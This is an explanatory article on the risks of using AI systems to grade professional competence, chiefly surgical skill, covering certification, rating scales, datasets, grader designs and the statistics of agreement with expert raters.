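# Risks when AI systems grade the competence of human professionals

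## What it means to grade a professional's competence

Professional assessment means judging whether a person can do skilled work well enough for others to rely on it. Members of the profession have traditionally done this themselves by writing the examinations, watching candidates at work and deciding who may practise. AI graders now do some of this judging. These are systems that turn a record of someone's work, such as video, motion data, speech or text, into a score or a verdict. Surgery has some of the most detailed research, in part because keyhole operations already use a camera. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these operations can therefore be recorded without extra equipment. Similar systems score language tests, written examinations, drivers and teachers.

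### Competence, performance and outcome

Suppose a surgeon removes a gallbladder by keyhole surgery. The operation is routine, and hospitals in England did more than 73,000 in 2023–24, according to *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Mainwaring, Guidozzi and colleagues, 2026). The surgeon works through small cuts while watching a screen. They have to clip and cut the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, without harming the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut.

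The video of that operation records a performance, which is what this surgeon did with this patient on this day. The outcome is what happens to the patient afterwards. Competence is the surgeon's standing ability to do the job safely across the cases it brings, including the badly inflamed gallbladder, the patient whose ducts run in an unusual place, and the operation that the surgeon ought to stop and hand to a colleague. Examiners have to infer competence because no camera can record it directly, and a tidy operation on an easy gallbladder is weak evidence of how the surgeon would handle a hard one.

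Outcomes are an imperfect measure of a surgeon's competence because they also depend on the patient's health, the team, the equipment and the care after surgery. Mascagni and colleagues add that outcomes reveal problems too late for anyone to act on them. Adverse events are also rare, which makes a single surgeon's rate noisy. Mascagni and colleagues put adverse events during surgery at about 2% of operations, so a surgeon who does 50 operations in a year should expect one. A surgeon whose true rate is twice as high would still have about a 13% chance of having none in 50 operations (0.96 multiplied by itself 50 times). Studies of some operations have found that surgeons with lower-rated technique have more complications, but this pattern across groups cannot establish whether an individual surgeon is competent.

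A grader may miss parts of even a single performance. In 2003 Way and colleagues analysed 252 bile duct injuries from gallbladder operations, using operative records and 22 videotapes. As Mascagni and colleagues recount, the main cause in 97% of cases was a visual illusion in which the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct. Poor technical skill accounted for 3%. The study covers one kind of injury and cannot be generalised to all surgery, but it shows that a technically excellent surgeon can smoothly and efficiently cut the wrong duct. Surgical societies therefore recommend that surgeons reach a "critical view of safety", a set of things they should see before dividing anything. Audits of video found that surgeons properly achieved this view in only 9% to 16% of operations.

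### From training to permission to operate

Formative assessment is meant to help someone learn, while summative assessment is meant to decide whether they pass. The American Board of Surgery, the private body that certifies general surgeons in the United States, runs exams of both kinds, and they look much alike. Its in-training examination has about 250 multiple-choice questions. The board's *Booklet of Information* (2025) describes it as solely a formative tool. The results go to the directors of training programmes, and nobody needs to pass it to become certified. The board's Qualifying Examination has about 300 multiple-choice questions, and a candidate who fails it cannot go on to the next stage.

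Formative and summative assessments differ in how people use the result. A wrong formative score may lead a trainee to practice the wrong things, while a wrong summative score can end a career or put patients under the care of someone who isn't ready. Summative scores therefore need much stronger evidence and a defensible cut score (the score that separates pass from fail). An institution can move an AI grader from formative to summative use without changing its code.

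Credentialing is a formal decision that someone may practise, and in American surgery several bodies share it. After medical school, a future general surgeon spends at least five years in supervised hospital training, called residency. The American Board of Surgery's *Certification Process* requires at least 850 operations as surgeon, including 200 as chief resident, and the programme director must attest to the candidate's surgical skill, ethics and professionalism. The candidate then takes a written examination, obtains a full medical licence and takes an oral examination on surgical judgement and decision making. Jalbert-Gerkens, in *American Board of Surgery Update*, describes the oral examination as three half-hour sessions over Zoom. A surgeon who passes receives a board certificate.

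The board leaves it to local bodies, which in practice means hospitals, to decide whether a certificate holder may operate. In its booklet, the board warns that the certificate does not imply competence in the full range of complex procedures, and advises local bodies to consider the applicant's training, experience, certification and patient outcomes relative to peers.

Very little of this chain involves the board watching anyone operate. According to Pryor, Lendvay and colleagues, in *An American Board of Surgery Pilot of Video Assessment*, the board sent people to observe surgeons in practice in its early years but soon gave this up as impractical. They write that the board has never rigorously assessed the technical side of surgery. It relies on the programme director's word and assessments that teaching surgeons make during residency. The rules still allow the board to send an observer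 at its discretion.

### The expert rater and the scale

When surgeons assess each other's technique, a qualified expert usually watches the operation, live or on video, and scores it on a written scale. The best-known scale is the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS). The rater marks each of several items, commonly from 1 to 5, guided by short descriptions of poor, middling and good work. Under tissue handling, a surgeon who grips too hard or tears tissue scores low, and one who is consistently gentle scores high. Other items include efficiency, which concerns wasted movement, and bimanual dexterity, which concerns how well the two hands work together. The rater usually adds the marks into a total.

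Versions of OSATS differ. Pryor and colleagues list five things that a reviewer looks at, while *SurgSkill-Bench* (2026), a set of 214 clips of simulated training tasks for testing AI graders, has six scores per clip along with the raters' written comments. Two related scales are narrower, with GOALS used for keyhole surgery and GEARS for robotic surgery. All of these scales are general enough to apply to many operations. That is convenient, but an item about handling instruments doesn't measure whether the surgeon identified the right duct.

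Other scales are designed for a single operation and take a lot of work to build. Mascagni and colleagues describe the one for COLOR III, an international trial comparing two ways of operating for rectal cancer. The researchers studied how 16 expert surgeons did the operation and found 101 variations in the tasks. Four rounds of anonymous surveys produced agreement on 83 tasks. The finished scale covers nine steps of the operation and rates each for exposure, execution, quality of the end product and adverse events. Its reliability coefficient was 0.883, where 1 would mean that scores reflected only real differences between performances. To join the trial, surgeons had to submit unedited videos and reach a minimum score from human raters, so this was a summative use of video.

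Cost is one reason institutions want a machine to take over the grading. Pryor and colleagues say that sending a surgeon to observe in person can average over $1,000 a case, counting the observer's time and travel, though the figure comes from a personal communication from one of the paper's authors. At that price, watching three operations by each of the roughly 25,700 surgeons the board surveyed would cost about $77 million. Video removes the travel, but an expert still has to watch the recording, and few experts have the time, so grading is slow as well as expensive.

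Raters also disagree. *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer* describes agreement between observers using the OSATS and GOALS scales as only moderate. A fixed model will normally give the same video the same score every time, which no panel of surgeons can guarantee, but that score can still be wrong. Developers commonly train these systems on human ratings, and Mainwaring and colleagues warn that the systems may inherit the limitations of the scales used for those ratings.

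### How close AI grading is to deciding careers

No surgical board yet uses an AI score to pass or fail a surgeon. The American Board of Surgery's certification requirements do not include one. The American Board of Medical Specialties, the umbrella body for 24 certifying boards including that one, still treats such use as a future possibility. Its *AI May Enhance Clinical Skills, Competence* (January 2026) reports on talks at its conference, where one speaker described current studies on the validity and reliability of AI assessment and another said that AI could come to affect board certification. Japan qualifies surgeons using video of their operations, but human judges assess the videos.

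Mainwaring and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of ways to assess technical skill in gallbladder removal, of which 41 covered human rating scales, 6 covered motion-tracking systems and 13 covered AI systems. They judged that no tool had enough evidence to support its use in credentialing surgeons or monitoring their performance. None of the studies tested whether scores correlated with patient outcomes in this operation. Because the human scales also fell short, an AI grader that matched them perfectly would still not have met the standard.

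Their search ended in August 2025, and new systems have appeared since. One is DeepSkill, which its developers described in *JAMA Surgery* in 2026. It tracks instruments in ordinary operative video. According to a Chinese news report, *研究人员推出智能手术技能评估系统* (朱, 2026), its scores agreed well with those of senior experts and held up on video from other centres. Even so, the developers present it as a tool for feedback, training and quality control.

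The American Board of Surgery has come closest to addressing the question, through a pilot in which human peers assessed videos of surgery. It set up a task force in 2020 and in April 2021 announced the pilot, which would run from June to December that year. Its *ABS to Explore Video-Based Assessment in Pilot Program Launching June 2021* described the aim as exploring whether video could be used for formative assessment of practising surgeons. The board would know who had uploaded and reviewed videos, but the ratings it saw would not include names.

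The board first surveyed 25,715 certified surgeons, of whom 4,853 (about 19%) replied. More than half of the respondents knew nothing about video assessment, and 55% were willing to try it. The board then invited 546 surgeons and randomly assigned them to three commercial video platforms. Each surgeon was asked to upload three videos of their own operations and to review six by other surgeons, whose names were withheld, using OSATS scores and comments. If everyone had finished, each video would have had two reviewers on average. Only 274 surgeons took an active part. Participation was higher on the two platforms whose staff kept in regular touch with their surgeons (100 and 112 active participants) than on the third (62). Pryor and colleagues note that many such platforms already offered AI evaluation, but the pilot did not use it.

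The results, published in *Annals of Surgery* in 2023, mostly cover surgeons' opinions. Of those who completed the pilot, 74% felt the feedback would help their practice. Of the 169 people who answered the follow-up survey, 77% wanted video assessment to be part of continuous certification, the programme surgeons follow to keep their certificates, and 58% wanted the board to pursue it for initial certification. Two-thirds thought it could help find and retrain underperforming surgeons. The obstacles were often practical. One surgeon could not install the software because of a hospital firewall, another had many patients who refused to be recorded, and 86% worried about how to film open surgery, where there is no camera inside the body.

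These numbers are encouraging, but they come from participants who had already expressed interest and who received education credit for taking part, as Pryor and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that raising the stakes would require examining rater training and reliability. They conclude that video assessment is a promising addition to certification, and that the board should keep exploring it as a low-stakes exercise in which surgeons take part and get feedback.

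The next project will study sensor-based training and certification in procedural skills. In *ABMS Collaborates with ABS and Stanford University on AMA Grant* (2026), the American Board of Medical Specialties announced on 13 January that Stanford University would receive $1.1 million over four years from the American Medical Association for the work. Carla Pugh, a Stanford surgeon, leads the project, and Andrew Jones, the surgery board's chief operating and assessment officer, is a co-investigator. Both co-wrote the pilot paper. The team plans to use mobile sensors to define competence and mastery numerically, in more detail than a human observer could, and to find out whether personal feedback from the measurements helps people learn faster.

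The announcement is a little ambiguous about how far this will go. It refers to putting data-driven "certification protocols" into practice, but the two boards are only to investigate what role the methods might have in certification. Mainwaring and colleagues found that existing motion-tracking systems measure things such as speed, path length and smoothness, but miss anatomical judgement, decision making and the recognition of errors. Whatever role the methods are given, the Stanford team will have to show that its sensors capture more of competence than that.

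Software already plays a small part in certification, if one counts programs simpler than AI graders. Under the American Board of Surgery's *Flexible Endoscopy Curriculum*, candidates must pass a programme that includes a hands-on test with an endoscope, a flexible camera for examining the gut. *Fundamentals of Endoscopic Surgery* describes how its designers built five tasks in a virtual-reality simulator, scored them for speed and precision, and set the pass mark by comparing groups of different ability. A candidate therefore has to pass a machine-scored test before becoming a certified surgeon. But every candidate faces the same artificial tasks and scoring rules, so grading them is much easier than judging a real operation on a patient nobody has operated on before.

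Hospitals may adopt AI grading before the national boards do, because they make credentialing decisions locally and would not have to wait for a board to change its examinations. Pryor and colleagues mention reports that some centres already use video assessment in credentialing practising surgeons, though they don't say who or what does the scoring.

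## How an AI system turns recorded work into a grade

An AI grader's score depends on a series of choices by its developers: what to record, which clips to use, whose judgements to treat as correct, how to train and test the model, what kind of score to give and where to set the cut score. A mistake in an early step usually carries through to the grade, because the later steps have no other information to correct it with.

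### Recording the work and choosing the clips

In keyhole and robotic surgery the camera is already inside the patient, so the operation largely determines what the video shows. For other work, developers have to choose the camera and where to put it. In *The Collection of a Real-World, Large-Scale Dataset for Automated Skill Evaluation*, Tanin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose a camera to film nurses changing the dressing over a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein, where a lapse in sterile technique can cause a dangerous bloodstream infection. They tried three. One could measure depth, which might have helped with tracking hands, but it blurred the print on the kit labels and swab packets. A camcorder gave a sharp picture but was too bulky to mount unobtrusively. They settled on a small action camera, mounted on a tripod at about head height and angled down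 towards the nurse's hands.

The team also agreed with the hospital to leave faces and sound out of the dataset, which protects the nurses' privacy. But one item on the assessment form is whether the nurse has put on a mask correctly. A camera aimed away from faces may not show that, so a grader trained on these videos might have to guess.

The dataset has 365 recordings, made in January 2026 during the annual competency exam at Houston Methodist Hospital. It extends video grading from surgeons to a routine task on which the hospital tests about 2,000 nurses a year. When the hospital previously had instructors review recordings, they found it more of a burden than watching in person. The dataset lacks some kinds of work, though. All the nurses worked on mannequins, and only 7.3% reported low or no confidence in the procedure. The team also discarded 16 recordings, for reasons that included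 educators stopping the session. If educators mostly stop weak performances, discarding those recordings leaves few examples of the work a grader most needs to recognise.

A full recording is usually too long to grade in one piece, so developers cut it up. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* (Kiyasseh, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes each step of how SAIS grades robotic surgery. A robotic operation to remove the prostate takes about two hours, but the developers rated skill only in the step where the surgeon sews the bladder to the urethra, which takes about 20 minutes and 24 stitches. From each stitch they took two clips of 5 to 30 seconds each, one of needle handling, when the surgeon gets the needle into position, and one of needle driving, when the surgeon pushes it through the tissue.

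The skill score therefore leaves out well over an hour of the operation, including the separation of the prostate from nearby nerves, which matters for the patient's sexual function afterwards. SAIS can recognise the gestures surgeons use in that step, but it does not rate how well they perform the step.

### Labels, training and the cut score

Each clip then needs a label, which is the grade the model should learn to give. For SAIS, trained raters judged needle handling by how often the surgeon regripped the needle (fewer times meant higher skill) and needle driving by how smoothly the needle went through the tissue. The raters practised on shared videos until they agreed more than 80% of the time, and they did not know how experienced each surgeon was (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023, *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*). When raters disagreed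 about a clip, the team kept the lowest score.

Keeping the lowest score biases the labels downward. Suppose two raters each misjudge one clip in ten, independently. A good clip gets a low label if either rater is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. A poor clip gets a high label only if both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. The model then learns from labels that are harsher than either rater's own scores.

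Labels also vary in who gives them and how much work each one covers. In the nursing dataset, an educator or a member of the research team marked each of 17 steps as "Met" or "Not Met" on a paper form while the nurse worked. Much research on surgery uses JIGSAWS, a public set of recordings of eight surgeons doing practice tasks with a surgical robot. One cardiac surgeon gave each attempt at suturing six scores from 1 to 5. To produce a running score, Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, cut each attempt into overlapping windows of about 1.7 seconds. They gave every window the scores for the whole attempt, so a clean stitch in a poor attempt is labeled as poor.

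In training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model can use anything in the recording that predicts the label, whether or not it has to do with skill. If one surgeon in the training set nearly always scores well, the model may learn to recognise that surgeon's habits. Developers can check for this by testing the model on people whose work it has never processed, but they don't always do it. Kiyasseh and colleagues found that all nine test videos in one public dataset came from surgeons who also appeared in the training videos. In the study by Hu and colleagues, every model that used video had a correlation above 0.8 with the human scores when it had trained on other attempts by the same surgeons. With unfamiliar surgeons, the researchers could say only that the correlations were above 0.6.

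Results on practice tasks can also overstate a model's ability. The 2026 review *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* describes a system whose gains came partly from clean, well-labelled data, so they are less certain to carry over to real operations. Tanin and colleagues have so far tested their software only on JIGSAWS, where it reached a training accuracy of 95%. Training accuracy measures how well a model fits the examples it was trained on, so this result is weak evidence of how the software would grade a new surgeon and no evidence of how it would grade a nurse.

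The trained model produces a score, and someone has to decide how high is good enough. SAIS gives each clip a probability between 0 and 1 that the work is high skill, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. Kiyasseh and colleagues say they had no clinical evidence for this threshold. They chose it because they had trained the model on equal numbers of low-skill and high-skill clips. Real operations are unlikely to contain such an even mix, so a hospital that kept the threshold could grade too many clips as high skill or too many as low skill.

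Other developers set the cutoff when they label the data. *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment* (Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) used videos of one step in cataract surgery, each with an overall score based on six ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers labelled a performance "expert" if it scored 3.8 or more and "novice" if it scored less. They fixed this threshold before testing, which kept them from choosing whichever one made their results look best, but that doesn't make 3.8 the point at which surgery becomes safe. The model has to learn to label a performance that scores 3.79 as novice and one that scores 3.80 as expert, even though the two are almost identical.

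SAIS grades a few seconds of work at a time, so grading a whole operation requires another rule. Kiyasseh and colleagues calculated the share of low-skill clips in each of 30 operations at a second hospital, and suggest that surgeons could use the results to find which parts of an operation to practise. They do not say what share would make an operation unacceptable, or how many such operations would make a surgeon unfit to practise. Anyone who wanted to use SAIS for credentialing would have to set and justify those limits.

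### Measuring how the instruments move

One type of grader tracks a surgeon's instruments and calculates how they move. It can get their positions from a surgical robot's own sensors or from software that finds the instruments in ordinary video. In the JIGSAWS dataset, the robot's sensors record 76 numbers 30 times a second. Video is easier to get but less exact, because movement towards or away from a single camera is hard to measure.

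Path length is the total distance that the tip of an instrument travels. If pₜ is the position of the tip at time t, then:

L = Σ |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

A surgeon who goes straight to the target has a shorter path than one who wanders. Smoothness is harder to define. Many measures use jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. With positions recorded at intervals of Δt, software can estimate it from four in a row:

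jₜ = (pₜ₊₃ − 3pₜ₊₂ + 3pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) / Δt³

Raw jerk favours slow surgeons, because following the same path at half the speed cuts the jerk to one eighth. A fairer measure corrects for the time taken, T, and for the path length:

S = (T⁶ / L²) × the average of jₜ²

A lower S means smoother movement. Suppose two surgeons each move an instrument 12 mm along a straight line in four seconds, and the system records the instrument's position once a second.

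| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions (mm) | 0, 2, 6, 10, 12 | 0, 5, 3, 11, 12 |
| Distance moved each second (mm) | 2, 4, 4, 2 | 5, 2, 8, 1 |
| Path length L (mm) | 12 | 16 |
| Jerk (mm/s³) | −2, −2 | 17, −17 |
| Smoothness score S | 114 | 4,624 |

Surgeon B starts too fast, backs up and then lunges. B's path is only a third longer than A's, but B's smoothness score is about 40 times worse. Jerk is very sensitive to small irregularities, including ones the surgeon did not cause. If the tracking software recorded A's second position as 5 mm instead of 2 mm, A's path length would still be 12 mm, but the smoothness score would rise from 114 to 1,052. Developers usually smooth the data to limit this problem, but smoothing can also remove some of the real tremor or hesitation they want to measure.

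To turn these measurements into a grade, the developer has to connect them to expert scores, either with a simple formula or by training a model. Hu and colleagues trained models on six motion features: the distance between the two hands, how fast that distance changed, and how fast each hand moved and turned. The models that had only motion data did worst of the seven designs the team compared.

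The reason may be that an instrument's position can be much the same whether or not the tissue tears. In one of their pictures, a surgeon pulls out a needle and the tissue visibly tears, which lowers the human score for respect for tissue. Motion measures also ignore anatomy, so a surgeon who pauses to identify the ducts may score worse than one who smoothly cuts the wrong duct.

### Learning the verdict from video

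A model that works directly from video, such as SAIS, at least has access to images of the torn tissue. SAIS learns from labelled clips. Training determines which patterns it uses, and nobody gives it a formula for smoothness or a definition of a regrasp.

SAIS takes in each clip both as ordinary colour frames and as optical flow, which maps how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. A vision transformer, a type of neural network for images, turns every frame into a list of numbers that describes its contents. This network had already learned general visual features, such as edges and shapes, from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so SAIS did not have to learn them from a few hundred surgical clips.

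The next stage relates the frames to each other and takes account of their order. It uses a mechanism called attention, which weights each frame by how much it should count towards the result. SAIS does this separately for the colour frames and the optical flow, then combines the two into one numerical description of the clip. Training moves the descriptions of clips with the same label closer together and those of clips with different labels further apart, which gives each label a typical example, or prototype. SAIS then compares a new clip with the two prototypes to calculate the probability that it shows high skill.

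Kiyasseh and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them, using the simpler task of telling needle handling, driving and withdrawal apart. Without attention, the share of its verdicts that were correct fell by about 20 percentage points. Removing either the colour frames or the optical flow lowered it by only about 3 points. The relation between frames probably matters so much because a single frame of a hand on a needle doesn't show whether this is the first grip or the fourth.

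The attention weights also partly indicate why a clip got its grade. In a low-skill clip of needle handling, the highest weights fell on frames in which both robotic arms held the needle, as happens when a surgeon changes grip. In a low-skill clip of needle driving, they fell on the moment when the surgeon withdrew the needle to try again. Both moments are relevant to skill, but the researchers chose these examples from clips that SAIS had graded correctly, so they don't show what it relied on when it was wrong. The researchers suspected that SAIS might sometimes use irrelevant frames, and later trained it to predict which frames human experts thought important.

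SAIS separated low-skill from high-skill clips fairly well at three hospitals, though its mistakes were unevenly distributed across groups of surgeons. Its bigger limitation is that it grades only a small part of a surgeon's work. The developers acknowledge that it can recognise only activities that people have already defined and labelled for it. It can rate how a surgeon handled and drove the needle, but it has no score for whether the stitch was in the right place, whether the finished join leaks or whether the surgeon dealt well with unexpected bleeding. Adding any of these would mean repeating the work of finding clips, agreeing on a definition and labelling examples.

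### Asking a general model to apply a written scale

A general vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words, seems to avoid the need for that labelling. The developer puts the rating scale in a prompt, attaches pictures from the operation and asks for scores. One part of the model converts the pictures into a form that the language part can process, and the language part then writes an answer. The developer can change the scale just by changing the prompt. However, the grade depends on how well the prompt describes what to look for, and some things that surgeons recognise at once are hard to put into words.

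*Systematic Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Artificial Intelligence* (Rau, Endo and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on surgical tasks that ranged from spotting instruments to rating skill from 1 to 5. On skill rating, the openly available Qwen2-VL scored 6% higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o and 35% higher than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures only compare the models with each other, so they don't show whether any of them rated skill well. The paper also found that tasks based on video were still difficult.

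A newer test shows more clearly how far such models are from usable grading. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, built SurgKnowBench, which combines 11 public datasets into 376,602 samples, and tested 17 models on it without extra training. The part about skill is much smaller and comes from a single dataset, HeiChole, which has 33 videos of gallbladder removal from three centres.

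The models got at most 16 still frames from each stretch of surgery rather than the video. For a 40-minute operation, that would be one picture every 2 minutes and 40 seconds, which is enough to show that the operation is progressing but not how steadily anyone's hands are moving. The models then had to give five scores from 1 to 5, based loosely on the GOALS scale. The prompt described efficiency, for instance, as "economy and fluency of motion and workflow", without explaining what a 2 or a 4 looks like. One of the five scores was for the difficulty of the case, which isn't a skill, but the benchmark averages it with the others.

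The table shows some of the results. Average error is the average distance from the human score, in points. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Large disagreements lower kappa more than small ones.

| Grader | Average error | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest score | 0.63 | 0.000 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 0.64 | 0.000 |
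| HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B (medical) | 0.77 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.81 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| Random scores | 0.91 | 0.016 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.109 |

The best kappa of any model was 0.143, which is very weak. No model had a smaller average error than a rule that ignores the pictures and always gives the most common score, and ten of the 17 had larger errors than random scoring. InternVL2.5-26B had the smallest average error of the models, but its kappa of zero means that it did not distinguish better surgery from worse. Most human scores lie near the middle of the scale, so a grader can stay close to them by avoiding very high and very low scores. A hospital that looked only at average error might therefore buy a system that cannot judge surgical skill.

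When the models checked for the critical view of safety in gallbladder operations, three of them matched 71% of the human scores by giving the most frequent answer every time. GPT-4o-mini matched 16%, about half of what random answers would get, because it often credited surgeons with a view they had not achieved. This mistake is worse than grading too harshly because the model approves work that could lead to a bile duct injury.

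Zhang and colleagues then gave 16 models a tool that outlines objects in a picture and a searchable library of textbooks, guidelines, tutorial videos and past cases. The tools helped the models recognise instruments and actions, but did not significantly improve any model's skill ratings on a set of especially hard cases. Looking up what good tissue handling means doesn't help a model much if it can't recognise it in the picture. In a stricter comparison that changed only whether five of the models could use the tools, skill ratings improved for two models and got worse for three.

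There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Two students provided the human skill scores, and the HeiChole team did not report how well they agreed, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The models were also far from the best available in late 2026. *How to Train a Surgeon?* (Maier, 2026) notes that those tested with the tools were mostly open models of moderate size, plus two small commercial ones. Stronger models might do much better, particularly if they could process continuous video, but SurgKnowBench hasn't tested that.

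Specialised training may not solve the problem either. Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *SurgXBench*, found that vision-language models trained on surgery often rely on weak clues from the surroundings instead of clinically meaningful evidence. A fluent explanation from such a model therefore does not reliably show that it based the grade on the surgeon's work.

### Decisions made off camera

All three designs start from a recording, so they miss whatever happened before it began. By then the surgeon has examined the patient, read the scans, decided that surgery is worth the risk, and chosen which operation to do and when. An inflamed gallbladder may be hard to remove because the surgeon waited too long or because the patient arrived late, and the video would look the same in both cases. A surgeon who rightly advises a patient against an operation produces no video, so a system that grades only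 operations gives no credit for that advice.

The nurses in Houston likewise started with a mannequin and an assigned task. On a ward, a nurse may also have to notice that the skin around the line looks infected, or ask whether the patient still needs the line. A perfect dressing change on a mannequin is no evidence that the nurse would do either.

Recordings can be incomplete even while the camera is running. The camera in a keyhole operation does not show the surgeon asking a colleague for advice or ignoring a warning from the anaesthetist. It shows what the surgeon did but not which alternatives they considered, so a lucky guess and a sound decision can look identical. The American Board of Surgery tests this kind of judgement in an oral examination, where examiners can ask candidates to explain their reasons, which a grader that has only the video cannot do.

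## Agreement with expert raters

Developers usually defend an AI grader by showing that its scores match those of expert raters. An agreement rate of, say, 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts agree with each other and how often two people would agree by guessing. It also matters whether the developers tested the grader on professionals whose other work they had used to train it.

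### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It does not correct for agreement by chance. If two examiners each pass 95% of candidates and independently choose whom to fail at random, they will agree on about 90% of candidates, nearly always because both passed them. Their verdicts would still be useless for identifying weak candidates.

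Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the agreement that the raters reached and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them passes people, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The examiners with the hat have a kappa of 0. But kappa depends on the candidates as well as the raters. If two raters are each right 95% of the time, independently of each other, their kappa is 0.81 when half the candidates are competent, but only 0.45 when 95% are. Kappa also doesn't show whether one rater is harsher than the other.

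For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between performances:

ICC = variance between performances / (variance between performances + variance from raters and error)

Like kappa, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) depends on the group being rated. Suppose a rater's error on GOALS, which has a maximum score of 25, has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the surgeons' true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the ICC is 36 / (36 + 4), or 0.90. If the surgeons are of similar ability and their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the ICC is 0.50. A developer can therefore get a higher ICC by testing on a mixture of students and consultants, even though the hard decisions are usually about people of similar ability.

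The ICC has several versions. One measures only consistency, so a grader could give everybody 3 points too few, fail many people who deserved to pass, and still score a perfect 1. Another measures the reliability of several raters' average score, and is higher than the figure for a single rater.

### Two referees for every video

Japan has some of the best evidence on how far expert raters agree when a surgeon's qualification depends on the ratings. The Japan Society for Endoscopic Surgery set up its Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System in 2004. Surgeons need at least two years of experience after their general certification before they can apply (Goto, Watanabe and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of the endoscopic surgical skill qualification system on conversion to laparotomy*). They then submit an unedited video of a specified kind of operation, which for bowel surgeons is the removal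 of a cancer from the lower colon or the top of the rectum.

Two judges score the video without knowing whose it is. *Clinical impact of Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System (ESSQS)* (Akagi, Endo and colleagues, 2020) describes two sets of criteria. One applies to every operation and covers the set-up, how independently the surgeon works, how well they expose the area, whether they recognise the anatomy correctly and how the team cooperates. The other covers each step of the particular operation. The system assesses some things that general scales of technique leave out, including whether the surgeon has identified the right structure.

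Akagi and colleagues report agreement of 0.31 among the judges in the first year. They do not name the statistic, but that would be low on any of the usual ones. Agreement improved after the society revised its criteria and held meetings at which judges worked towards a common standard. Over four years, 537 of 1,114 applicants (48.2%) passed.

The urologists who run their own branch of the system have published more detailed figures. In *Reliability of laparoscopic skills assessment on video*, Matsuda, Kanayama and colleagues (2014) analysed 1,220 videos of surgeons removing a kidney or an adrenal gland between 2004 and 2011. Two referees from a pool of 42 judged each video, and they agreed on whether the surgeon should pass in 68.9% of cases. In an earlier report, *The Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System in Urological Laparoscopy*, Matsuda and Terachi (2011) gave a figure of 65.7%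 for the first six years, so agreement seems to have risen a little with experience.

Referees disagreed partly because they had different standards. A surgeon needed 60 points out of 75 to pass. The referees' average scores centred on 62.7, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. An average video would therefore get about 60.3 from a referee who was one standard deviation harsher than the typical referee, and would fail with one who was two standard deviations harsher. Chance probably explains part of this spread, because referees judged different videos and some judged as few as 16. But Matsuda and colleagues found that the differences between referees were statistically significant.

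Matsuda and Terachi likewise found that several referees deviated significantly from the others. The final pass rates for the videos each referee judged were still similar, which suggests that using two referees evened out some of the harshness and leniency. An AI grader working alone would have no second grader to offset its own harshness or leniency.

### What a perfect grader would score

The Japanese figures make it possible to estimate how well an AI grader could do against human verdicts. Suppose that every video has a correct verdict and that each referee reaches it with probability a. Suppose also that the referees make their mistakes independently, and are as likely to fail a good surgeon as to pass a poor one. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

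a² + (1 − a)² = 0.689

This gives a ≈ 0.81, meaning that each referee is right about 81% of the time. Even a perfect grader would therefore match any one referee on only about 81% of videos. Under these assumptions, a grader that matched a referee 90% of the time would have to be reproducing some of that referee's mistakes. A grader that matched the referees 75% of the time, though it would look mediocre, would agree with them more often than they agreed with each other.

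The assumptions are convenient but unrealistic. The referees may not be equally good, and if one is right 95% of the time, the other only has to be right 71% of the time for them to agree as often. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because some videos are harder to judge than others. In an extreme case, both referees might always be right about 38% of the videos and toss a coin for the rest. They would still agree 69% of the time, but each would be right only 69% of the time. I would therefore treat 81% as closer to an upper limit than to a best guess, at least for two equally good referees.

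Kappa for the urology referees was probably about 0.35. Their observed agreement was 68.9%, and the overall pass rate was 60.2%. If each referee passed 60% of videos, they would agree by chance 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and kappa would be (0.689 − 0.52) / 0.48. But the referees' own pass rates may have differed from the overall rate, and kappa is sensitive to them. Goto and colleagues give an annual pass rate of about 20% to 30% for the society's examination. If each referee passed 25% of videos, chance agreement would be 62.5%, and the same observed agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17.

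Researchers can also make a grader look more accurate by testing it only on videos where the experts agree. In the simple model above, two referees who agree are right about 95% of the time, so a perfect grader's score would rise from 81% to 95%. The score would rise only because the researchers had excluded the 31% of videos that were hardest to judge. Those videos probably include many of the borderline surgeons for whom the decision matters most.

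Igaki, Kitaguchi and colleagues (2023) used videos from the Japanese system to train an AI grader in *Automatic Surgical Skill Assessment System Based on Concordance of Standardized Surgical Field Development*. They started with 650 videos of bowel surgery that surgeons had submitted for qualification, and trained a model on 60 videos with high scores. The model measures how closely the view in a new operation resembles the standard views that experts create before they cut. On 60 other videos, its scores correlated with the referees' scores at 0.81.

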